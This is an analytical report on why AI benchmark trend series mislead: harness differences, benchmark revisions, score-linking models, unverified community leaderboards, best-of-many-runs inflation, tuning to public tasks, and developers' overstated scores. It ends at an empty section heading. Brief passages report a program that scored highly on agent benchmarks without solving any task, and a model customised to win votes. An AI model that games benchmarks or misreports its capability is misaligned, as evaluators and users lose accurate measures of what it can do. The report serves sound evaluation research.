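Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. They also repeated runs without changing anything, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. In one exception they cite, ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

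None of the three harnesses was consistently better. On the 45 hardest tasks, each scored highest for some models. Changing the harness typically changed the result on 13% of these tasks, the same share as repeating a run with the same harness. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, which four of the models also attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

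With some models, the choice of harness did make a clear difference. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

Arjmandi compared each developer's own harness with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower with Anthropic's harness than with the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher with OpenAI's. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero. The Opus interval runs from −10 to 7.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

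The small average difference for Opus combines two larger differences that nearly cancel out when weighted by the number of tasks. Anthropic's harness was 9 points worse on 61 tasks from company codebases and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and presents it as something for a new experiment to test. The results also call for caution because the selection favoured tasks on which the two developers' harnesses had produced different results in a first round.

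These findings are compatible with the large effects on ARC-AGI-3. Liu and Han tested three complete coding tools, all of which let a model see what it has done so far. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning from experience, but its Standard harness withholds the model's earlier reasoning. Large effects seem to appear when a harness lacks something the task requires. In another experiment that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

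Epoch AI's figures of 11% and 15% are also the largest differences for single models, whereas the two experiments report averages as well. Liu and Han found single-model differences of up to 14 points, but these differences went in both directions.

A chart of average scores might still be reliable if it mixes some good coding harnesses. A frontier chart is more vulnerable because it plots the highest score so far, which favors lucky pairings of model and harness. Even when two results use the same harness, their scores still vary randomly. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of about 12 points only half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times out of five.

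### When the benchmark changes

Operators also change the tests themselves, sometimes without a new version number. When Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, the operator had just rewritten the standard instructions to explicitly invite the model to pass on notes with each action. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the six models already tested would keep their old scores because testing them again would cost about $40,000. The earliest results therefore come from slightly different conditions than later ones.

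Corrections to a benchmark can have a much larger effect. Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 40% of those in Tier 4, and has since produced a corrected version, v2. If a model gets no credit on faulty problems, the highest possible score on the original version of the three easier tiers is 57%. To correct for this, Epoch AI divides the old score by 0.57 in its capabilities index.

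For example, a model that scored 40% on the old version would enter the index at about 70%. If the same model scored 70% on v2, a chart that joined the raw scores would show a jump of 30 points with no change in the model. The division is an approximation that assumes a model never gets a faulty problem marked right by luck, and that the sound problems are about as hard as the faulty ones would have been. Testing the model on v2 avoids these assumptions, and Epoch AI uses the v2 score whenever a model has both scores.

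When an operator can't test every old model again, an analyst can link the versions by using the models that took both. Costa fits a straight line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + ε

Here g is the scale on which the analyst compares scores (such as a logarithm), α is a constant shift, β is the slope, and ε is random error. If β equals 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount on that scale and leaves the trend's slope unchanged. Any other value of β stretches or compresses the differences between models.

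Costa applied this to METR's January 2026 change of task set from version 1.0 to 1.1, using seven models with time horizons on both. A doubling of the time horizon on version 1.0 corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on version 1.1. This is a slope of 1.206 on logarithmic scales, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

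If values doubled every seven months on the old version, the same models' values would double every 5.8 months on the new version (confidence interval 5.0 to 6.9 months). A chart that used old values for early models and new values for recent ones would show an acceleration caused partly by the change of tasks.

Seven models are too few to measure the slope well. Costa calculates that they give an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure with the same probability would take 31 models, and METR had re-estimated only 14 when it introduced the new version.

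Costa also estimates that 23 shared models are needed for MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. His data include six. Both requirements assume that additional models' scores would be as noisy and as spread out as the existing ones. An operator could use fewer models by deliberately choosing weak, average and strong ones, since a wide range makes a slope easier to measure.

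The MMLU comparison also depends heavily on the choice of scale. The same six pairs of scores give a slope of 0.976 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the change of test looks like a simple shift. The slope is 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. Costa considers the logit a natural choice for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but not the only defensible one. Even a good fit would not prove that the two tests measure the same ability, because MMLU-Pro demands more reasoning.

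### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

Linking becomes more complicated with dozens of benchmarks, since few models have taken more than a handful of them. The statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

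An example shows how two models can be compared without a common benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have α = 1, and the easier one has difficulty 0. Model A takes both and scores 73% on the easier one, which puts its capability at 1. It scores 27% on the harder one, which must then have difficulty 2. Model B takes only the easier benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 0. Model C takes only the harder one and also scores 50%, so its capability is 2. B and C have the same raw score, but A's results on both benchmarks show that C is stronger.

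With real data, many models provide such links. The original analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the published ones. Infinitely many solutions fit equally well, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. To settle on one, the analysis sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its α to 1. Epoch AI's published index converts the result to a different scale.

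This method makes long trends possible, but it doesn't correct for differences in how models were tested. Many outside leaderboards in the data use different harnesses for different models, and the equation has no term for the harness, so these differences end up in the capability estimates or the random error. The single capability number is also a simplification. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. The newest benchmarks have so few high scores that the analysis probably overestimates their difficulty.

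When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of effort or from different hosting companies, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This also prevents a faulty host from lowering a model's result.

Taking each model's best score on each benchmark may produce a profile that matches no configuration anyone has run, with a mathematics score from maximum effort and a coding score from medium effort. This rule also favours models tested at more settings. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, a model that performs equally well at six settings gains almost 4 points on average over an equally good model tested at only one. Recent models tend to offer more effort levels than older ones, so the rule may make the trend slightly too steep.

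The index's treatment of FrontierMath has a similar side effect. The index includes the old version and v2 as separate benchmarks, and drops a model's old score if it has a new one. This avoids counting nearly the same test twice, but it leaves no model with scores on both versions, so the two can be linked only through other benchmarks.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similar capability scale to study how fast AI services are getting cheaper at a given level of quality. Ten benchmarks, called anchors, connect older models to newer ones on this scale. Six of them showed signs that their questions may have leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998.

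Removing the six anchors changed the price trend much more. Zhu's main estimate, which uses a cautious method of allowing for errors in the capability scores, is that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, or 0.51 in natural logarithms. Removing the anchors lowered the annual rate by 0.17 under this method, with an interval that includes zero, and by 0.40 and 0.51 under two other methods that give faster declines. Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem, because a slope depends on the distances between models, and two scales can put models in the same order but at different distances from each other.

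### Gaps and ratios

Some series, such as the lead of closed models over open ones or the price of completing a task, combine two measurements. Each point needs both, taken under compatible conditions. Suppose the best closed model scores 60% on a benchmark. The best open model would score 55%, but the benchmark's operator hasn't tested it yet, so the best posted score for an open model is 40%. A chart would show a lead of 20 points when the true lead is 5, and the lead would appear to collapse when the missing score was added.

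An analysis that relates two measurements may be impossible if too few systems have both. Costa wanted to relate AI systems' time horizons to the computation used to train them. Of his 62 systems, 43 had an estimate of training computation and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both. All the systems with time horizons were closed models, whose developers often keep training computation secret, so the seven are a poor guide to the rest.

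Zhu's price per completed task multiplies the price of a token by the number of output tokens a model needs for a fixed set of tests. If the price per token halves and the number of tokens triples, the task costs 50% more. One of these two figures exists for only one date, so the price per task can't be compared across dates.

Zhu recovered monthly prices from archived web pages, but the token counts come from a single round of measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis in July or August 2026. Zhu applied each model's count to all earlier months, so 66% of the per-task observations depend on a count made later. A model's calculated price per task can therefore change only when its token price does, and the series doesn't reflect any update that made the model more or less wordy. It can still reflect changes in the mix of models on sale.

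The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that another team, Emberson and Roodman, identified as the cheapest for their level of performance. That team estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. All twelve of Zhu's intervals for the change in price per task include zero, and Zhu concludes that the data do not establish a decline. This doesn't contradict the thirteenfold estimate, because the data cover too few of the same models to test it.

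An analyst can avoid the worst of these problems by recording the dates of both measurements behind every gap or ratio, and leaving the cell blank until both measurements exist. In Zhu's case, this would remove most of the history, because prices go back to February 2024 but token counts begin in the summer of 2026.

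## Why are unverified community submissions left out?

Operators keep most community submissions out of their official series because they can't tell how the scores were produced. An outside team may have reported the best of many runs, tuned its system to tasks anyone can download, or failed to record which model it used. But leaving these results out can make the series understate what a model can do, because outside teams have sometimes scored far higher with a model than it scored in the official test.

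### What ARC Prize checks

Scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are self-reported unless marked otherwise. ARC Prize gives each submission a light review but doesn't verify it by default, and warns that it can't confirm the scores are authentic. It asks readers to examine the submissions themselves.

ARC Prize has described its checks differently over time. It verified the scores on an older list in 2024, according to its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. A March 2026 version of its community page, on what looks like a test site, called the submissions "community-verified". The page of 25 November 2026 no longer uses that phrase and displays the self-reported scores.

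On that date the list had 22 entries. ARC Prize had run five of them itself on unpublished tasks from the two older benchmarks. The other 17 scores come from public tasks, including all 14 for ARC-AGI-3. Three of those 14 are between 99% and 100%.

### How an outside team gets a verified score

An outside team must publish its full solution, not just downloadable weights. It then submits a notebook on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The notebook must run without manual help, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize's board picks the claims worth checking and consults its academic panel when it wants a second opinion. Staff review the code, replace the public tasks with hidden ones, and run the notebook.

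They accept the new score if the system did about equally well on both sets of tasks. The permitted difference depends on the benchmark version:

| Benchmark | Public tasks compared with hidden ones | Largest permitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Easier | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equally hard | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Harder | 15 points |

The 3-point limit is strict enough to reject honest submissions. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 hidden tasks of this kind. If a system's true score is 54% and each task is an independent draw, its score on them has a standard error of about 4.5 points. That score would fall outside the limit about half the time, even if the system's public score were exactly right. The risk is smaller if ARC Prize has matched the two sets closely in difficulty.

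The 15-point limit for ARC-AGI-3 is looser than it looks, because scores should be higher on the hidden games than on the public ones. A system that scores 90% on the public games and 76% on the hidden ones would pass, even though its hidden score is more than 14 points lower than expected.

ARC Prize considers only exceptional submissions for verification, and it reimburses up to $2,500 for each new high score it reproduces. Checking every submission would be expensive for any operator. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, estimates that repeating just the runs in its own collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

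### Reporting the best of many runs

Suppose a system's true score is 50%, and single runs vary around it with a standard error of 5 points. If a team makes ten independent runs and submits the best one, the expected score is about 57.7%.

To derive this, measure each run's luck in standard errors, so that z = (score − 50) / 5, and assume that z follows a normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the chance that a single run falls below z. The best of ten runs falls below z only if all ten do, and the chance of that is Φ(z)¹⁰. The derivative of this expression is the probability density of the best run, and averaging z over that density gives

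E[best z] = ∫ z × 10 × Φ(z)⁹ × φ(z) dz ≈ 1.539

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. The expected best score is therefore 50 + 5 × 1.539, or 57.7%. The same calculation works for other numbers of runs:

| Runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% |
| 5 | 55.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% |
| 20 | 59.3% |
| 100 | 62.5% |

A series that includes such scores can rise without any technical progress. If teams make 10 runs in one quarter and 100 in the next, all with equally good systems, the expected top score goes up by almost 5 points. ARC Prize's community table has no column for the number of runs, so readers can't correct for this.

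Five points is a large spread for repeated runs on the same tasks. Liu and Han cite ten identical SWE-bench Verified runs whose highest and lowest scores differed by 6 points, which suggests that the best run was about 3 points above the average. But teams also try different prompts and settings, and choosing the best of those inflates the score further when the differences between them are mostly luck.

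ARC Prize's annual competition deals with the problem by using two hidden sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, about ten per team. Teams saw their scores on one set during the contest, and the organisers ranked them on the other at the end. An entry that had been lucky on the first set was no more likely than any other to be lucky on the second. A verification run on a community submission works the same way, because the system that got 57.7% by luck would be expected to score 50% on its next run.

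### Tuning to public tasks

Rerunning a system on the same tasks would not reveal whether its builders had fitted it to those tasks. A team that can see every public game can study the ones its system fails and add instructions until the system passes. This is ordinary engineering and needn't involve cheating, but the score is then a poor guide to how the system would do on games its builders had never seen.

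In April 2026, ARC Prize added its own entry to the community list, called Human Intelligence Harness and described as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". It scored 95.3% on the public games. Claude Opus 4.8 later set a record among verified models with 1.5% on the unpublished games. The comparison is rough, because the games differ and the list doesn't show which model ARC Prize's entry used. Even so, with a gap this large, much of what looks like machine ability in a community score could be human knowledge built into the harness.

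The outside teams' best score on the public games rose from 50.2% in an entry dated 13 March to 100% in one dated 29 July. That week, the verified record was 30.2%. A trend built from the community list would have shown ARC-AGI-3 as solved by late July, but GPT-6 Astra, with the minimal harness, did not reach 62.7% until September.

Public tasks also end up in training data. ARC Prize noted in 2024 that many leading language models had trained on material from the code-sharing site GitHub, including solutions to ARC Prize's public evaluation tasks.

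Hidden tasks reduce the problem but don't remove it if they closely resemble the public ones. While verifying Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize (2025) noticed that the model used the benchmark's colour codes correctly, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many ARC tasks. It believes models are overfitting to its first two benchmarks in this way, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". Verified scores on those benchmarks may therefore also be too high, though probably by less than scores on tasks with public answers.

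*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's program scored 73% to 100% on eight benchmarks for AI agents without solving any of their tasks. A high score from an unknown system is therefore weak evidence of capability until someone has looked at what the system did.

### Missing records

An analyst has to know which model produced a score to plot it by release date. The SWE-bench leaderboards often lack this information. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that only 61 (46%) had a single usable model tag. Even the usable tags were inconsistent. For example, "claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet" stood for the same model, and some teams had entered a web address instead of a name.

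Anyone can recompute the scores, because the benchmark's maintainers publish a verdict on every task from the same official grading software. But information about what the team tested is missing.

Submissions that use the same model can have very different scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine harnesses, and the number of problems solved ranges from 168 to 317 out of 500. That is a difference of 29.8 percentage points, while the top 30 submissions are all within 8.8 points of each other. A team's harness can also change over time. Three submissions from the same team, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 problems on different dates. On a chart without model names, that would look like 23 points of progress in AI models.

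Liu and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to the harness alone, because the teams also differed in effort and in how closely they tailored the harness and model to each other. The records don't have enough detail to separate these causes.

The ranking also can't reliably separate leading submissions that are close together. The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 of the 500 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish them. Liu and colleagues compared the 29 pairs of adjacent submissions in the top 30, problem by problem, and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. They found many significant differences on a larger version of the benchmark, which has 2,294 problems and whose submissions differed more in ability.

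ARC Prize's community page has a similar gap. Its table doesn't name the underlying model for any of the 14 ARC-AGI-3 entries, so a reader who wants a model's release date has to look for the model's name by following the links.

### Many rows for one model

Community submissions can also make advances look more frequent on a benchmark than they are in the underlying technology. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used Epoch AI's archive to measure how long eight leading developers took to beat their own records on 24 benchmarks. The typical gap was about three months, with medians between 2.5 and 3.3 months in seven areas such as coding and mathematics.

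Dave and colleagues left ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and the coding benchmark Aider-Polyglot out of the main analysis. These benchmarks had been gaining about 6.2, 5.6 and 3.8 rows a month, respectively. They attribute this growth to variants of the same models and repeat submissions from the community. Including these benchmarks would have mixed the pace of submissions with the pace of model releases.

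Calling this pace orders of magnitude faster than major releases seems too strong. If eight developers each released an improved model every three months, together they would add about 2.7 rows a month, and the busiest of the three benchmarks grew a little over twice as fast. Some of the extra rows may also be official, because ARC Prize often tests one model at several levels of reasoning effort.

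The exclusion still makes sense for a study of release dates. If an analyst fits a line through every row, a model tried by 20 teams counts 20 times as much as a model tried by one. Each extra row is also another chance for a lucky score to set a record. Keeping one row per model, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, removes most of the problem, but the analyst needs the model names for this.

### The audit of Hugging Face leaderboards

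Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, set up a much larger system of self-reported scores in early 2026. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that a benchmark's page can host a leaderboard that automatically collects results from individual models' pages. The file for each result needs little more than the benchmark's name and a number. Notes on the setup and a link to a source are optional.

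In October 2026 the AI company VIDRAFT audited these leaderboards and published the results in its own post. Blanco (2026) describes the audit in detail in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*. VIDRAFT found 44 official leaderboards with results, containing 1,108 rows from 102 organisations. None of the rows, including those in first place, was marked as verified.

A score in an unmarked row may still be correct, because Hugging Face awards the mark only if the evaluation ran on its own computing service, HF Jobs, with a particular software package, inspect-ai. A careful university group that tested a model on its own machines would not get the mark. The audit therefore found that nobody had used this one form of proof, but it did not estimate how many scores are wrong.

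VIDRAFT had an interest in the subject because its own model, FINAL-Bench, led 11 of the 44 leaderboards, but the findings make those leads look less impressive. On four of the 11, its lead was less than half a point. On MMLU-Pro, it led by 0.12 points, and the estimated standard error of the difference was 0.42. Its score of 100 on a 2026 mathematics contest came from taking the most common answer among 16 attempts, while the average attempt scored 98.75. Anyone can repeat the count of verified rows through Hugging Face's public interface, which is described in its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*.

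Setup notes were often missing too. Only 17 of the 33 first places held by other organisations had any. Without notes, a reader can't tell whether a score of 100 came from one attempt per question or 16.

"Verified" can mean different things, so anyone filtering a dataset by it needs to check which meaning applies. Evaluation Cards, a site that displays test results, awards a checkmark when an organisation submits its data through its own Hugging Face account, according to the site's *Get a verified checkmark*. The checkmark confirms who sent the score, so a developer's own score could carry it without any independent test. ARC Prize's label means that its staff ran the system on hidden tasks.

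### The case for outside systems

Outside teams have sometimes held the best results. In December 2025, the top verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, which ARC Prize also verified. Johan Land's system reached 72.9% in February 2026.

Poetiq wrote software that has an existing model repeatedly propose, check and improve a solution, rather than training a new frontier model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% without this software. Anyone who used only the official scores of plain models in December 2025 would have missed 23 points of ability that anyone could already pay to use. Poetiq also reported a similar gain with Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

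For some purposes, then, a series of results from plain models measures the wrong thing. A company that wants to know which jobs it can automate, or a government worried about misuse, needs to know what a determined team can do with a model once it is on sale. Official tests with a minimal harness tend to underestimate that.

Outside systems may also preview what ordinary products will do later. Chollet and colleagues expect general methods of this kind to move into the commercial models themselves. If they are right, a chart that omits outside systems will show some advances only when a developer adopts them, and those advances will appear to have originated with the new model.

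Poetiq's success is a better argument for verifying more outside work than for accepting unverified scores. Its result counts as strong evidence because ARC Prize ran the system on hidden tasks. The 17 self-reported scores on the community page have had no such test.

Verification doesn't cover every system, however. A company that keeps its code secret can't use ARC Prize's verification route, and neither can a team whose system needs more than 12 hours or $10,000. DreamTeam, one entry on the community list, cost $18,000 to run on the public games. None of the list's ARC-AGI-3 entries had a verified score in November 2026, although the testing policy already had a rule for that benchmark. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from the list whether any of the three systems scoring near 100% on this newest test had learned to play unfamiliar games.

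### Separate series and audit trails

ARC Prize responded to Poetiq by creating a separate leaderboard category called Model Refinements. An analyst can similarly draw one line on a chart for models in a standard harness and another for the best verified system of any kind. Self-reported scores can appear as unconnected points, which shows the claims without implying a trend.

If Poetiq's score were plotted on the same line as plain models' scores, the frontier would jump by 16.4 points without a new model. A later model that scored 50% on its own would then leave the frontier unchanged, even though it beat every earlier plain model by more than 12 points. Separate lines would show both advances. The gap between them would also roughly measure how much outside software adds, provided that the chart includes cost. Poetiq's software added 23 points but raised the price per task 38-fold, from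 $0.81 to about $31.

Readers can't judge from a label whether to believe a score, but better records would help. Ganhotra (2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Under this norm, every published score should come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which requirements the tests assume but the tasks don't state, how they checked for leaked answers, and what remains uncertain. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, readers should also get a separate score for that part.

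Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that had passed human review. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026, partly because some tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but retracted that advice in July after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Both times, it published its conclusions but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so others can't recalculate old scores without the faulty tasks. If a benchmark's tasks are broken, its scores are bad measurements even when an operator can reproduce them perfectly.

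The proposal covers the benchmark better than the submission. A record of a community result would also need the exact model version, the harness, the cost, the result on each task and the logs. Standard formats such as the one behind *Every Eval Ever* make this easier, and a complete file would have answered most of the questions that Liu and colleagues had to work out by hand. It would also let an operator spend its limited testing budget on the claims that look most credible.

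Records from the submitting team can't fully replace an independent run, because a team can leave out failed attempts. A platform that logs every attempt automatically could provide the full count, as long as the team did all its testing there. If the team also tests on its own computers, the practical check is still a new run on tasks the team has not seen.

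## How far can developers' own scores be trusted?

Developers usually publish a model's scores on the day they release it, while a benchmark operator's result may take weeks. Until then, anyone who maintains a trend series has to use the developer's figures or leave the newest entries blank. In comparisons with independent tests, developers' scores are on average roughly 1 to 5 percentage points higher. A few have been much further off, usually because the developer tested a different model or setting from the one customers got.

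Most scores have no second result to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Those organisations can be of any kind, so this figure doesn't measure how often developers exaggerate.

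Developers also disclose less about their tests than outside testers do. When a developer and an outside tester both reported results, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of the fields for settings needed to repeat the test, while the developers filled in none.

*The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two copied some or all of their scores for competing models from other reports, and only eight reran the competing models under one setup. An analyst using a launch table should therefore take only the scores for the developer's own model and look up the others at their source.

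### Epoch AI's check of GPQA Diamond scores

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, with its own results. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
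| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third-party result that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's.

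For each of eight models, Epoch AI divided the difference between the developer's score and Epoch AI's own score by the standard error of Epoch AI's score. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 59% of the time. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

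The small differences are better evidence for this than the significance tests. When the standard error is 3.2 points, a developer could exaggerate a score by 6 points without the difference being statistically significant. The standard errors are also too large for this comparison, because they include how much scores might change with different questions, and Epoch AI and the developers used the same ones. Epoch AI averages 16 runs of the 198 questions for most models, which leaves less than 1 point of error from variation between runs.

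The sample has only one benchmark and one model per developer, and Epoch AI warns that the result may not apply to others. GPQA Diamond is also an easy case for agreement between scores, because the harness has little effect on a multiple-choice test. Even on this benchmark, Epoch AI found a 10-point discrepancy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the sample leaves out because its one Anthropic model is Opus 4.1.

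### A broader comparison with a larger gap

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found a larger average excess of 5.0 points (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6). Sam Donahue carried out the study as a fellow of SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research. He tracked nearly 450 models but found only 194 cases, across 15 benchmarks, in which a developer and an independent tester had both scored the same model on the same benchmark.

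SPAR's *How We Built This* explains how the project matched developers' scores with independent ones. The project took independent test results from Artificial Analysis, developers' claims from the site LLM Stats, and both from Epoch AI's database. A language model grouped the different names for each model and benchmark. When its confidence in a match was below 85%, the project ran the same prompt three more times and accepted the match only if all three answers agreed. The project then graded each pair of scores by whether the model, benchmark version and test setup were the same.

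The lowest grade, Bronze, covers pairs with explicitly different setups. If the 194 cases include some of these, part of the 5-point gap comes from test settings rather than exaggeration. The project lists other weaknesses, including its reliance on a single language model to check matches. An audit of its methods found 27 issues, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models and an arbitrary rule for excluding outliers. In the project's example of a matched pair, the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported a score of 83.7%, and an independent test found 83.5%. The methodology page describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which is inconsistent with an average of 5.0.

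Subtracting 5 points from every developer's score would be a poor correction. If the 194 cases are independent, the width of the confidence interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Many developers' scores must then be close to or below the independent result, while others are 15 or 20 points too high.

Donahue also compared American and Chinese developers and found no statistically significant difference in how much they over-reported. The project's home page gives a p-value of 0.29, while Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives 0.13. Neither figure supports adjusting Chinese developers' scores down more than American developers' scores.

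The study is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, because test setups can differ in more ways across 15 benchmarks than on one multiple-choice test. Developers also tend to report a model's best scores. For example, OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort".

### Are models better at the tests developers report?

If a developer trains a model to do well on a particular benchmark, an independent run will reproduce the inflated score. Neither comparison above can detect this, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a test that might.

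The paper calls a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers has ever published a score on it. Nine benchmarks created since 2024 met this definition, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The paper compares them with ten others from the same period for which none of the eight developers had published a score. It estimates each model's ability separately from each group, using a shared benchmark, the anchor, to put the two estimates on one scale. It repeats the calculation with different anchors.

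Estimated ability averaged 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. The frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals about two and a half months of progress. The paper puts it at a sixth of a year, or two months, which would fit the faster pace of 0.69 units a year that it found after April 2024.

The paper also divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each anchor, to check whether the difference could be due to chance. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so a random division produced a difference this large about one time in five. The paper therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the benchmarks they report or publish scores selectively.

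A moderate effect could still have gone undetected. If the random differences roughly follow a bell curve, the effect would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant.

The test can also barely detect a boost that all models share, because the predicted scores depend on the gap between capability and difficulty. Suppose special training raises every model's effective capability on one benchmark by 0.3 units. Lowering that benchmark's difficulty by 0.3 would explain the scores equally well, so the models' estimated capabilities would hardly change. A difference should appear mainly when some models benefit more than others, and even then, averaging over all models may cancel part of it.

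The definition of "optimized-for" is also loose. Publishing one score on a benchmark doesn't prove that a developer trained for it, and developers can train for benchmarks they never report scores on. The test also doesn't check whether developers' own figures are accurate, because much of its data comes from Epoch AI's runs and outside leaderboards.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

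Meta had tuned the second-place version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", for conversation. The downloadable version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. On 8 April LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and promised to add the downloadable version. That version came 32nd, according to an 11 April post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

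LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid customised models at the time, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". LMArena later changed its policy. Meta denied reports that it had inflated Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version. But in January 2026, its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

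The error on LMArena came from testing a different model, one the public could not download. Most datasets would still have counted the ranking as verified, because an independent operator had collected the votes. Maverick also passed Epoch AI's check on GPQA Diamond, although its 2.8-point excess was the largest of the eight. An accurate score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a developer's other scores are accurate.

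### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

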